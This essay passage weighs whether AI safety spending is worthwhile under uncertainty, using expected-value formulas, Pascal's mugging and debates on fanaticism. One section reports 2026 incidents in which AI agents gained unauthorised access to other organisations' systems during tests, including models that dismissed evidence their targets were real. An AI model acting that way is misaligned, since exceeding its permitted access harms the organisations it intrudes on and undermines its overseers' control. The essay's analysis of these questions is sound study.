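The example favors safety work most by assuming that the best other use of $100 million is worth only $100 million. Greaves and MacAskill use mosquito nets against malaria as their benchmark, and estimate that distributing them saves 0.025 lives per $100. At that rate, $100 million saves 25,000 people. If d is one in a million, the safety work saves only 8,000 people on average, even if AI is certain to be feasible, so a donor who cares only about people alive today should buy the nets.

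To match the nets, d must be at least about three in a million if AI is certain, and one in 8,000 if AI has a 2.5 per cent chance. A calculation in the discussion of *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a similar threshold. Reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save present lives more cheaply than the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends if it cost less than $234 billion. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, that reduction would cost $1 trillion.

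Greaves and MacAskill still favour safety work, because they also count the people who could live in the future. But their estimate of the danger is deliberately low. The median researcher in one survey they cite put the existential risk from human-level AI at 5 per cent, 50 times their figure. If $100 million of safety work averted the same share of that larger risk, it would save an average of 400,000 present lives, provided AI is feasible. It would then do more good than the nets if the chance that AI is feasible were more than 6.25 per cent.

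A government usually asks instead whether its citizens would be willing to pay for the protection, and few governments would otherwise spend $100 million on mosquito nets for other countries. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on giving great weight to future generations, because the standard cost-benefit analysis that governments already use also supports it. A project can therefore be worth funding for a government even if a charity could do more good by spending the money elsewhere.

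Jones applied the government's kind of reasoning to the whole American economy, counting only people alive today. In his central case, AI brings a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the next decade. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's entire national income would remove a quarter of it. It would then be best to spend 15.8 per cent of national income on safety every year. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

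But in Jones's model, as in the formula, the size of the risk is multiplied by the effectiveness of the spending, so if either is low enough, the work isn't worth its cost. When he ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount to spend was zero in 33.1 per cent of them. By his approximation, the first dollar spent in the central case yields about $3 of benefit. If we take his 1 per cent as the risk given that AI is feasible, that benefit drops below $1 once q exceeds about two-thirds. On those assumptions, a critic who showed that AI was 70 per cent likely to be impossible would have a good case against spending anything.

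#### A hundred people and a 1 per cent chance

Chalmers asked for much less than Jones did, only for a hundred or so people to think hard about a 1 per cent chance of a singularity. At $200,000 each per year, a hundred people would cost $100 million over five years, the same as the work in the example. With a 1 per cent chance of AI, their work would have to lower the risk by at least one in 800,000 to be worth the money.

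It is hard to say whether they could do that, and Chalmers did not claim that they would. But he pointed out that a hundred people on this problem would leave thousands free to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. So few people would hardly be missed from other work, which makes his argument persuasive at a probability of 1 per cent. The argument doesn't extend to a large programme, which would draw many people and a lot of money away from other problems.

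### When many conditions must hold together

Some critics argue that safety work is unlikely to be useful by listing everything that would have to be true. Machines that rapidly improve themselves would have to be logically possible, physically possible and affordable. They would have to be dangerous unless someone took special care, and arrive too fast for people to learn from small mistakes. Researchers would have to be able to solve the problem, avoid making it worse, and be right to start now. If each of these eight conditions has an 80 per cent chance, the chance that they all hold is about 17 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it is 0.4 per cent.

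Multiplying in this way counts some doubts more than once. Anything affordable is physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible, so if there is an 80 per cent chance that the machines will be affordable, that figure already includes any doubt about the first two conditions. Removing those conditions raises the result from 17 per cent to 26 per cent.

Several of the other conditions are not necessary for safety work to matter. A machine that never improved itself could still do great harm if it was capable enough when people built it, or if they ran a million copies. A slow arrival would give people more time to correct mistakes, but they might not use it. Multiplying the probabilities of all the conditions gives the chance of one scenario, which is lower than the chance that safety work matters in some scenario.

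The list is still useful as a check on d, which has conditions of its own. Suppose that AI, if feasible, brings a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. A project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a method that would remove the risk, and there is a one-in-five chance that the companies building AI would use it. Then

d = 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. If the chance that companies would use the method were only one in 500, d would be one in ten million, and a 2.5 per cent chance of AI would no longer be enough. Someone who thinks only about whether AI is possible, and whether the method would work, could easily miss this.

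The value of working on a danger also depends on what share of it the work can remove. Suppose unfriendly AI had a 60 per cent chance of wiping out humanity and some other danger had a 10 per cent chance. The same money would do more good against the other danger if it could remove more than six times as large a share of that danger as of the danger from AI.

### Work that turns out to be unnecessary

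Stuart Armstrong, who researches catastrophic risks, wrote in a LessWrong post called *Wasted life* that one of the most optimistic things anyone could tell him was that he had wasted his life and done nothing relevant or useful. He would be very happy to hear it if it were credible.

A reader replied with an example from a previous job in disaster planning. The reader wrote a document for use if the reader and many colleagues died, and every three months destroyed it and wrote a new one. Nobody ever opened any of them. The reader said none were wasteful, because people could know only in retrospect that they would not need them, and losing the core technical staff would have cost the company an enormous amount.

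If AI is impossible, the documents were unnecessary, but writing them was not a mistake, just as paying for the option of a refund is not a mistake when the trip goes ahead. The objection to safety work confuses being unnecessary with being a mistake if it moves from "AI turned out to be impossible" to "nobody should have done the work". In the example with a d of one in a million and a 2.5 per cent chance of AI, the work is worth doing even though it has a 97.5 per cent chance of proving unnecessary.

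Hindsight is also unreliable when it favours the work. If AI arrived and a project with a d of one in a billion prevented a catastrophe, people would be grateful, but the project's funders would have been lucky, like someone who spends their savings on lottery tickets and wins.

Another reader of Armstrong's post raised the possibility that the risks are real but his work does nothing to reduce them. A third compared work on AI risk to trying to prevent the Hindenburg airship disaster by thinking about flying carpets. If that comparison is right, d is zero, and the work may have been a mistake from the start, because people could have noticed they were studying the wrong thing.

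When asked what would convince him that his work was irrelevant, Armstrong answered that the easiest evidence would be a safe AI built by people who had taken no precautions. That would be evidence about d, because it would show that AI was possible and that it was safe without his help. Evidence that AI is impossible would make his work unnecessary for a different reason. If that evidence were strong enough, he should stop, but it would not follow that he should have stopped earlier.

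### Finding out first

If the value of safety work depends on whether AI is feasible, it may seem sensible to find that out before paying for the work. Suppose the work costs $100 million and, if AI is feasible, would be worth $800 million, which is its value when d is one in ten million. Suppose also that a study could establish for certain whether AI is feasible.

Someone who thinks AI has a 2.5 per cent chance of being possible should not pay for the work now. But there is a 2.5 per cent chance that the study would find that AI is possible, and the work would then bring a net gain of $700 million. The study is therefore worth up to 0.025 × $700 million, or $17.5 million. Someone who gives AI an 80 per cent chance would do the work anyway, so the study could help only by saving the $100 million if AI turned out to be impossible. The chance of that is 20 per cent, so the study is worth up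 to $20 million. The study is worth most, $87.5 million, to someone at the break-even probability of 12.5 per cent, for whom doing the work and not doing it have the same expected value.

These figures are upper limits on the value of a study, because no real study could settle whether AI is possible. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about the question since Turing, and another $17.5 million would probably not end the argument. A study is worth nothing if no plausible result would change what people do.

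It may be easier to learn about d. Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of being feasible, but a proposed method has only a one-in-ten chance of working at all. If it works, d is one in ten million, and if not, d is zero. The full project would cost $100 million and bring an expected benefit of $64 million, so it isn't worth funding. But a $5 million pilot that revealed whether the method works would be a good investment. There is a one-in-ten chance that the pilot shows the method works and leads to a full project with an expected value of $540 million after costs, so the pilot's expected gain is $49 million after subtracting its own cost.

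Chalmers had this sort of case in mind when he wrote that people need to think about the problem before they can judge whether thinking helps. Greaves and MacAskill make the same point about money. Even if every direct attempt to improve the far future looked like a poor use of money today, research into which attempts would work might be a good use of it. They add that society could instead invest its money and spend it when a better opportunity appears. They cite a historical return of about 7 per cent a year above inflation on risky investments such as shares and housing, a rate at which a fund doubles in roughly ten years.

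Delaying the work reduces its expected benefit if AI might arrive in the meantime. Suppose d is one in a million for work that starts now, and half that for work that starts after a five-year study of feasibility. If AI has an 80 per cent chance, starting now is worth $6.3 billion and waiting is worth about $3.1 billion. Waiting would avoid a 20 per cent chance of wasting $100 million, but it would reduce the expected value by more than $3 billion. If AI has a 2.5 per cent chance, starting now is worth $100 million and waiting is worth $97.5 million before subtracting the cost of the study, so the two options are worth nearly the same.

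Waiting can also raise d. Researchers who start later will know more about the machines they are trying to make safe, and may have software that automates most of the work. That is a good reason to postpone work on details that depend on a design nobody has chosen yet. It is a weaker reason to postpone work that takes a long time whatever tools people have, such as agreeing on international rules. People can study feasibility and work on safety at the same time. The two overlap, because anyone trying to make a system safe has to find out what it can do.

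### What the work is worth if AI is impossible

The worked example sets s at zero, the assumption most favourable to the objection. This may be nearly right for some work, such as a theory of how a superintelligent machine could preserve its goals while rewriting itself, but it is clearly wrong for work on systems that already exist.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for defining AI safety broadly, as the effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems of any kind. This includes work on bias, misinformation, privacy and adversarial robustness (making a system hard to fool with inputs designed to mislead it). These problems would remain even if someone proved that no machine could match a human being.

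The problem of keeping software agents within their instructions would also remain if AI were impossible. In 2026 such agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part in an attack on another company. In September, Anthropic (2026) described four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

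The companies whose systems these agents entered had a problem whether or not the agents count as intelligent. Searle would have denied that the agents had any motives, and Landgrebe and Smith would deny that they have general intelligence. Research on making agents respect limits, or on noticing when they don't, is still useful to these companies, whatever happens later.

It is harder to say how much of this benefit is due to safety research. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet, as its staff intended, so ordinary computer security might have been enough. But Anthropic also argues that a model should behave well when other protections fail. It found that its models had dismissed evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, a fault that better security would not have corrected.

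Even a modest s makes a considerable difference. If s is not zero, the break-even probability is

(c − s) / (d × L − s)

If d is one in ten million and s is zero, the break-even probability is 12.5 per cent, as in the example. If the work would recover half its cost in a world without advanced AI, s is $50 million and the break-even probability drops to about 6.7 per cent. If s is $90 million, the break-even probability is about 1.4 per cent, so a 2.5 per cent chance of AI is now enough. If s is at least $100 million, the work pays for itself even if AI is certainly impossible.

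The formula also counts s only when AI is impossible. Work that makes today's agents safer would do so whether or not AI is possible, so the formula understates the total value of such work.

A critic could fairly reply that if the main benefit is safer software today, people should aim for that directly instead of working on machines that may never exist. Work designed for today's agents might produce the same benefit for half the money. It would then be the best other use of the money, and c would rise. Doctorow made a political version of this reply when he proposed that people build digital public goods first and return to Bengio's worries later. The reply is strong against work whose justification depends on its benefits to present-day software, but weaker against work that is useful for both present-day software and possible future AI, because that work doesn't have to be the best option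 for either purpose alone.

### Safety work that does harm

So far d has been positive or zero, but safety work could also make a catastrophe more likely or more severe. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI Safety* that safety work in general may do this. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so if she is given it, she could die instead of breaking a few bones.

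Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A serious safety failure will happen sooner or later.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be.
3. Safety work delays the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.
5. So people should not do safety work.

They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They exempt precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not grow more dangerous over time.

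One could deny (1) and say that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect safety takes great precision, whereas doing damage takes none. Even if safety and danger stayed balanced on average, one bad spell would be enough. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't make it certain that one will be on the scale the argument needs. If there is a fair chance of avoiding a failure that large, the case for safety work is stronger.

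The argument also gives too much weight to the first failure. An early fall saves the climber only if she then stays on the ground. An early failure of AI could save a great many lives if people responded by giving up dangerous AI or learning how to avoid a larger disaster. If they carried on as before, the larger disaster would still come, and preventing the small one would be a gain. The 2026 break-ins, which were far less serious than a failure in this sense, did not stop companies from releasing more capable models. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the net effect of safety measures is complicated if catastrophe is inevitable.

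Some safety work does not resemble the climber's chalk. A commenter on a LessWrong post about *AI Safety* complained that the paper overlooks the main measure many safety advocates want, pausing or halting development, which is closer to talking the climber down. Cappelen and colleagues also discuss fixing handles to the rock, which would make a fall less likely and give her something to grab as she fell. They concede that this could be a great idea even if it let her climb higher.

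Their worry is most convincing for work that makes AI easier to sell or build. They point out that AI will attract more funding if it seems safe, and dangerous AI may then arrive sooner. Research on how to control a system may also teach people how to make it more capable. The sensible response is to estimate d as the net reduction in risk. Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by two in a million and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by one in a million. Then d is 1.2 − 0.4, or 0.8 in a million, and the project may still be worth it. If the possible increase were three in a million, d would be zero.

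Greaves and MacAskill think it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That seems right for the field as a whole, though not for every project in it.

If d is negative, raising q instead makes the work less harmful, because there is less chance of a dangerous machine for it to assist. Cappelen and colleagues list the impossibility of extremely powerful AI among the replies to their argument. A critic who is confident that AI is impossible can still object to the cost of safety work, but has little reason to call it dangerous.

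## Very large harms and very small probabilities

An expected value calculation sets no upper limit on L, the loss from a catastrophe, so if L is large enough, safety work is worth its cost however unlikely AI is and however little the work reduces the danger. Yampolskiy makes L infinite by appealing to the infinite value of the universe. But the same reasoning would justify offerings to a thunder god, as long as there is some chance that he exists and might end the world. A critic can fairly ask whether the case for friendly AI is any better.

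### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God even if they doubt he exists. If he exists, believers gain an eternity in heaven, and if he doesn't, they lose only some worldly pleasures. An infinite gain multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the wager favours belief whether the chance that God exists is one in two or one in a trillion.

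A standard objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might punish people who believed only for the reward. Each god adds an infinite gain or loss to the calculation, so the wager alone cannot show which one to worship.

Pascal's mugging creates a similar problem with finite numbers. Yudkowsky invented the term, and Bostrom later made it into a story about Pascal and a mugger. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues the story. A stranger in an alley claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal 10¹⁸ days of happy life in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks the chance that the stranger will deliver is 1 in 10¹⁶. He values each happy day at 1 unit, and the wallet also at 1 unit, so the expected gain is

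10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99

Pascal is delighted with the bargain. His friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers first asks for the victim's probability and then names a payoff large enough to outweigh it. If Pascal had said 1 in 10³⁰, the stranger could have offered 10³² days.

Arnauld suggests that Pascal allow for his own mistakes. Suppose half of all muggers have a 1-in-10¹⁶ chance of being honest, the other half have a 1-in-10²⁰ chance, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. The average chance is then about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If a mugger seems more honest and offers an apparent 50 per cent profit, the offer is actually worth only 0.75 units, and Pascal should refuse it. A mugger who seems less honest has to promise 1.5 × 10²⁰ days to offer the same apparent profit, and that promise is actually worth about 7,500 units. So Pascal should plan to trust the muggers who look least trustworthy. He should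 also accept the original offer, which is still worth 50 units after the correction.

Yudkowsky considers payoffs like these too small to show the real difficulty, because he would give a random stranger less than a 1-in-10¹⁸ chance of having such powers. The difficulty he had in mind comes from a common rule for judging far-fetched claims, which halves a claim's probability for each extra bit of information needed to describe it. Even a number as enormous as 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ has a short description, so the payoff can grow much faster than the probability falls. He thinks claims about the ordinary universe, with its roughly 10⁸⁰ visible atoms, should not cause this problem.

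Russell's characters also imagine donors who must choose between funding nets that ward off fevers and a project to build "magical machines". These donors are trying to estimate how much good they can do, and nobody is inventing a payoff to outwit them. But their estimates of small probabilities may still be too high. If the true chance is 1 in 10¹⁵, and people are equally likely to guess 1 in 10¹⁴, 1 in 10¹⁵ or 1 in 10¹⁶, their average guess is 3.7 times the true chance. The same could be true of guesses about d, the amount by which safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe.

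### Doctorow's question

Writing on Pluralistic in April 2026, Doctorow compared Bengio's case for precaution to Pascal's wager and added his own objection, asking "how do you know when you've lost?" He wrote that people had already spent more than $1.4 trillion on AI without producing the godlike machine, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it would take another $2 trillion to $3 trillion. Doctorow saw no reason why the enthusiasts would stop if that failed too.

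This money went on building AI, whereas Bengio wants to make it safe, so much of the complaint is aimed at the wrong people. If the builders spent another $3 trillion and made no progress, that would be some evidence that AI is infeasible, and safety work would be worth less. Finite figures also give people a point at which to give up, which is when the chance of AI falls below the break-even probability. An infinite payoff gives no such point, so Doctorow is right about Yampolskiy's version of the argument.

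Doctorow's question is awkward even for people who use finite figures, because repeated failure lowers the probability that AI is possible so slowly. Suppose a project breaks even at a 12.5 per cent chance of AI, and someone started in 1956 with a 10 per cent probability that AI was impossible and a first-year chance of success of 1 in 300. In Davidson's simplest model, the probability that AI is possible would fall to 12.5 per cent only after about 18,500 years of failure. To give up sooner, this person would need other evidence, such as a convincing proof that AI is impossible or signs that the work does not reduce the danger. Doctorow is right to be suspicious of defenders who cannot say what evidence would change their minds.

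### Which probability has to be small

Yudkowsky complains that people call an argument a Pascal's wager just because its stakes are high. He says the wager fails because its probability is low, and that high stakes do not make a probability low. If a doctor says that one in ten people with your symptoms will die without an operation, your life is at stake, but the advice is not a Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky says he rejects multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts when considering human extinction. If something has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, he expects something else to have a larger chance.

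In April 2026 Thornley argued that whether work on AI is a Pascal's mugging depends on the probability that your own act averts a catastrophe. On this view, defenders of the work are mistaken when they conclude, as they often do, that it cannot be a Pascal's mugging because the probability of an AI catastrophe is not tiny.

He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley says he will make it land heads if you give him your wallet. You think this is almost certainly false, but the stranger reminds you how many people's fates depend on the coin. When you say that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50 per cent. That is no reason to hand over your wallet, because doing so would almost certainly make no difference.

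The relevant probability for safety work is therefore (1 − q) × d, the chance that AI is feasible multiplied by the reduction in risk. Thornley thinks this probability is high enough for his readers because they are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. Those connections are a good reason to think his readers have a better chance than the stranger in the alley, but they give little indication of how much better. Most people are probably just as close to someone who could end a war, yet very few could bring about its end.

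#### One person's share of a large project

A single donation to a large project may have only a tiny chance of deciding whether the project succeeds. Yudkowsky does not count this as a Pascal's wager if the project as a whole has a serious chance of success. The essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes a similar point about seatbelts. Driving one mile carries about a 1 in 500 million chance of dying in a crash. Drivers who considered each mile separately and ignored any risk below 1 in 100 million would never wear a seatbelt, although their lifetime chance of dying in a crash is about 1 in 100. The essay concludes that people should judge repeated acts together, and do the same with the acts of many people working towards one goal.

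One reader accepted this for seatbelts but not for joint projects, because drivers can control what they do on later journeys, while donors have much less influence over what other donors do. That objection is reasonable for someone giving $10, but a government or large foundation that pays for the whole programme can base its decision on the programme's total effect.

#### The chance of causing harm

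A reader replied to Thornley that small chances of preventing a catastrophe come with small chances of causing one. Many people who work on AI safety believe that some of the field's respected projects increase the danger, but they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that both probabilities matter.

Raising the stakes does not help people who are unsure whether d is positive or negative, because a larger L makes the possible harm larger too.

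### Risks of one in a million

Societies often guard against very unlikely disasters. Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, gives the example of jet engines, which fail about once in 400,000 hours of flying and cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airliners still have more than one engine, and pilots practise in simulators for emergencies that most of them will never face. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to devastate the planet, although the chance of one hitting the Earth in a given century is between one in a million and one in ten million.

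Most people consider these precautions sensible, so Lewis suggests that nobody should dismiss a probability of one in a million or more as Pascalian. He leaves open whether people should reason differently about a probability like 1 in 10⁶⁰. He says that if some of the precautions are wasteful, that is because they cost more than they are worth, not because the probabilities are too small to consider.

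The asteroids are a better comparison for AI than the engines. There are millions of flights a year, so a precaution that saves one flight in a million will save aircraft fairly often, and the airlines can check that it does. A project to prevent a single catastrophe will probably never have a visible success. But astronomers can base their estimates on past impacts and observed orbits, while researchers have nothing comparable for estimating the effect of a project on friendly AI.

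One commenter on Lewis's post thought the important distinction was between probabilities based on good evidence and made-up ones. In the commenter's view, a one-in-a-trillion chance would be worth taking seriously if it came from good astronomical data, whereas a made-up figure could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis agreed that the quality of the evidence matters, but preferred to lower estimates based on weak evidence and then take the results at face value.

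### Policies for tiny probabilities

Philosophers and donors have proposed three main ways to deal with tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs: take them at face value, ignore those below some threshold, or shrink estimates that rest on weak evidence.

#### Accepting them

Wilkinson defends fanaticism in *In defence of fanaticism*. This is the view that for any sure gain and any probability, however tiny, some finite payoff is large enough that the tiny chance of it is better than the sure gain. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bed nets that will certainly save one life or on research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

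Wilkinson's own intuition is to save the life, but he does not trust intuitions about small probabilities. Jurors, for instance, are as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in a million.

He also argues that the ways of avoiding fanaticism are worse than accepting it. One way is to set a limit on how good the world can be. But if enough people lived well in ancient Egypt, the world may already be close to that limit, and saving a life today would add almost nothing. Aid workers would then need to know about ancient Egypt before deciding whom to help, which is absurd.

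But fanaticism also has disturbing consequences. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that someone who accepts it will almost inevitably prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. They imagine our descendants choosing between creating a finite utopia and looking for ways to achieve infinite value, which they are nearly sure is impossible. If these descendants were fanatical, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search and continue until they were completely certain it was hopeless, which might never happen.

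Fanaticism also makes safety work very easy to justify. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10²⁴ future people and assumes that $4,000 of bed nets saves one life. On those figures, spending $4,000 to reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁴ would be as good as buying the nets. This standard is so easy to meet that meeting it does little to recommend safety work.

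#### Ignoring them below a threshold

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes that people treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the payoff. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. With a threshold of, say, one in a billion, Pascal would refuse to give a mugger his wallet in exchange for a promised reward if he thought the chance of receiving it was below that threshold.

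Such a threshold would not rule out all safety work. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that spending $1 billion would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and *Some thoughts on fanaticism* considers 1 in 100,000 implausibly high for a threshold. In an interview on Tiny Points of Vast Value's *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen agrees that people who ignore tiny probabilities can still prioritize the long-term future.

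What a threshold excludes depends on how outcomes and projects are divided, and people can divide them as finely as they like. Beckstead and Thomas point out that ten happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable. Anyone who applied a threshold to each way separately would have to ignore them all. Safety work has the same problem. If AI has an 80 per cent chance of being feasible, a $100 million project with a d of one in a million has a 0.8-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe. A donor with a threshold of one in a million would reject ten such projects considered one at a time, but accept them as a single $1 billion programme.

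The threshold also makes tiny differences in probability far too important. Beckstead and Thomas compare a gamble whose chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is just below the threshold with one whose chance of creating a single life is just above it. Under a simple threshold policy, the first gamble cannot be better, even if the two probabilities differ by only trillionths of a per cent.

Kosonen (2024) shows in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that people who ignore small probabilities are vulnerable to a "money pump", a series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that such people need a rule for deciding which improbable outcomes to ignore, and that some of the available rules lead back to the fanatical verdicts.

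*Some thoughts on fanaticism* tries to repair the policy by grouping similar outcomes together and reducing their weight gradually as they approach the threshold. Its writer admits that the repair fails for a gamble with two million equally likely payoffs, each 100 times the previous one, because every payoff would still fall below a one-in-a-million threshold. The gamble is so strange that people could probably accept this failure. It is harder to accept that the policy gives different answers depending on how people divide up the work.

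#### Shrinking weak estimates

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. He wrote that its supporters often told him it was worth funding "even at a tiny probability of success". He called this argument a form of Pascal's mugging, and noted that the institute's most prominent people also rejected it.

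Karnofsky thought that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause, but he objected to this argument and this organisation. He expected the institute's theory of friendly AI to prove irrelevant, and thought that if it had any effect, it would increase the danger. In his view, it encouraged people to build machines that act on goals of their own, when they could build "tools" that only work out the options and show them to the user. In 2026 many AI systems act as agents rather than only as tools, but this does not show that the institute's theory would have made them safe.

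He had explained in 2011 why he distrusted arguments that rely on tiny probabilities. Estimates of how much good a charity does are unreliable, so people should combine them with what they already know about charities. Very few charities do an extraordinary amount of good, so an unreliable estimate that a particular charity does is probably wrong.

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply on LessWrong, illustrates this with a charity that hopes to invent "metawidgets". Before anyone investigates, the possible returns on a donation are:

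| Return | Probability | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.99% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01 |

An analyst then reports that the return is 100. Half the time the analyst reports the true return, and the rest of the time the analyst picks one of the three possible returns at random. A report of 100 is therefore four times as likely if the true return is 100 as otherwise. This raises the highest return's contribution to the donor's expected return from 0.01 to about 0.04, and the total from 0.51 to about 0.54.

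The reply accepts this reasoning but denies that it defeats the case for preventing extinction. In one of Karnofsky's examples, the value of charities follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one charity has an estimated value of 10. On that curve, a value of 10 is about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely than a value of 0. Someone who starts with such an extreme assumption has almost ruled out very effective charities before looking at any evidence.

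The search for dangerous asteroids suggests that this assumption is too extreme. According to the reply, an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, so the chance in any century is about one in a million. Astronomers spent roughly $100 million to rule out an imminent one. If their work removed the whole risk for a century, it saved about 10,000 present lives on average, at $10,000 each. By the reply's figures, international aid could save a life for $1,000, so the search was the better choice only for people who also give weight to future generations. But the search shows that preventing an unlikely catastrophe can be reasonably good value.

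The reply also describes a simpler adjustment, which treats an estimate as either right or worthless. If someone estimates d at one in a million and there is a 1 per cent chance that the reasoning behind the estimate is sound, the adjusted figure is one in 100 million. A $100 million project that seemed to be worth $8 billion would then be worth at most $80 million. A sceptic can reject a project on these grounds without calling it a mugging, but should first check whether the estimate already includes such a discount, to avoid counting the same doubt twice.

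Sceptics also cannot shrink an estimate as much as they like. The journalist Dylan Matthews objected that nobody could know whether a $1,000 donation reduces the risk from AI by, say, 1 in 10¹⁷ or 1 in 10⁶⁶. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) that 1 in 10⁶⁶ is not believable for anything. By his rough calculation, it is less likely than someone being caught, in a given second, by a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb, with a tied election and two lottery wins as well. He is right about that figure, but a donor still has to choose between 1 in 10¹⁷ and much larger probabilities, and most of the disagreement is within that range.

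Shrinking estimates is the most useful of these policies for real decisions, because it makes people ask how good their evidence is. But it only helps them decide which probability to believe. They still need a policy for tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, and a mugger can always name a larger payoff. To resist every mugger, Pascal would have to assume that the chance of a payoff always shrinks faster than the payoff grows, and he might then be unable to recognise an enormous opportunity.

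### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that every policy for dealing with very small probabilities has a serious drawback. Suppose you are dying and have a ticket that is certain to give you one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with a probability of 0.999. This seems a good trade, so you accept. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and keeps making offers that multiply the years by ten and reduce the probability by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die that night.

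Each trade seems to be an improvement, but the last ticket seems much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory of how to value such gambles must have at least one of these faults:

- It is reckless, which means it would give up any sure gain for a tiny chance of a large enough payoff.
- It is timid, which means it sometimes refuses a slightly lower chance of a payoff, however much larger the payoff is.
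- It is non-transitive, which means it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

Recklessness is very nearly what Wilkinson calls fanaticism. A probability threshold makes a theory timid, but the theory can still recommend very risky trades. With a threshold of one in a million, you would accept the first 13,808 trades and refuse the next, having already swapped a certain year of life for a ticket with about a one-in-a-million chance of working. Shrinking the estimates does not help either, because in this story you know the exact probabilities.

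An upper limit on value also makes a theory timid. Suppose that 10¹⁰ happy years would bring you very close to the limit, and that you can choose between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives you 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra happy years would add almost no value, so under such a theory you should choose the first gamble to avoid a one-in-two chance of one more second of misery.

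Beckstead and Thomas do not favour giving up transitivity, but they think the problems with the other options make it reasonable to take this one more seriously. A summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a more permissive view, on which people can rationally accept or reject fanaticism. On that view, a donor could rationally support a long shot, but could not tell others that they must do the same.

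Philosophers have not solved this problem, so critics cannot dismiss reckless reasoning as a simple mistake, and defenders cannot treat it as ordinary arithmetic. The case for friendly AI would be better if it did not depend on such reasoning.

### When safety work is ordinary insurance

The values of q and d determine whether the case depends on reckless reasoning. If a project costs $100 million and the catastrophe would cause a loss of $8 quadrillion, as assumed earlier, the project is worthwhile for the sake of people alive today as long as its chance of averting the catastrophe is above 1 in 80 million.

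| q | d | Chance of averting a catastrophe | Worthwhile for people alive today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in a million | 1 in 1.25 million | Yes |
| 97.5% | 1 in a million | 1 in 40 million | Yes |
| 97.5% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 400 million | No |
| 20% | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1.25 billion | No |
| 99.9999% | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | No |

With q at 20 per cent and d at one in a million, the project is much like the search for asteroids. Its chance of averting a catastrophe is close to Lewis's one in a million, and the chance for a larger programme of such projects would be well above that. Such work is ordinary insurance, provided that the estimate of d is reliable.

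Doubts about whether AI is possible are unlikely to change this, because q would have to be above 98.75 per cent. A low d is a bigger worry, since nobody has good evidence that every project on friendly AI reduces the risk by enough.

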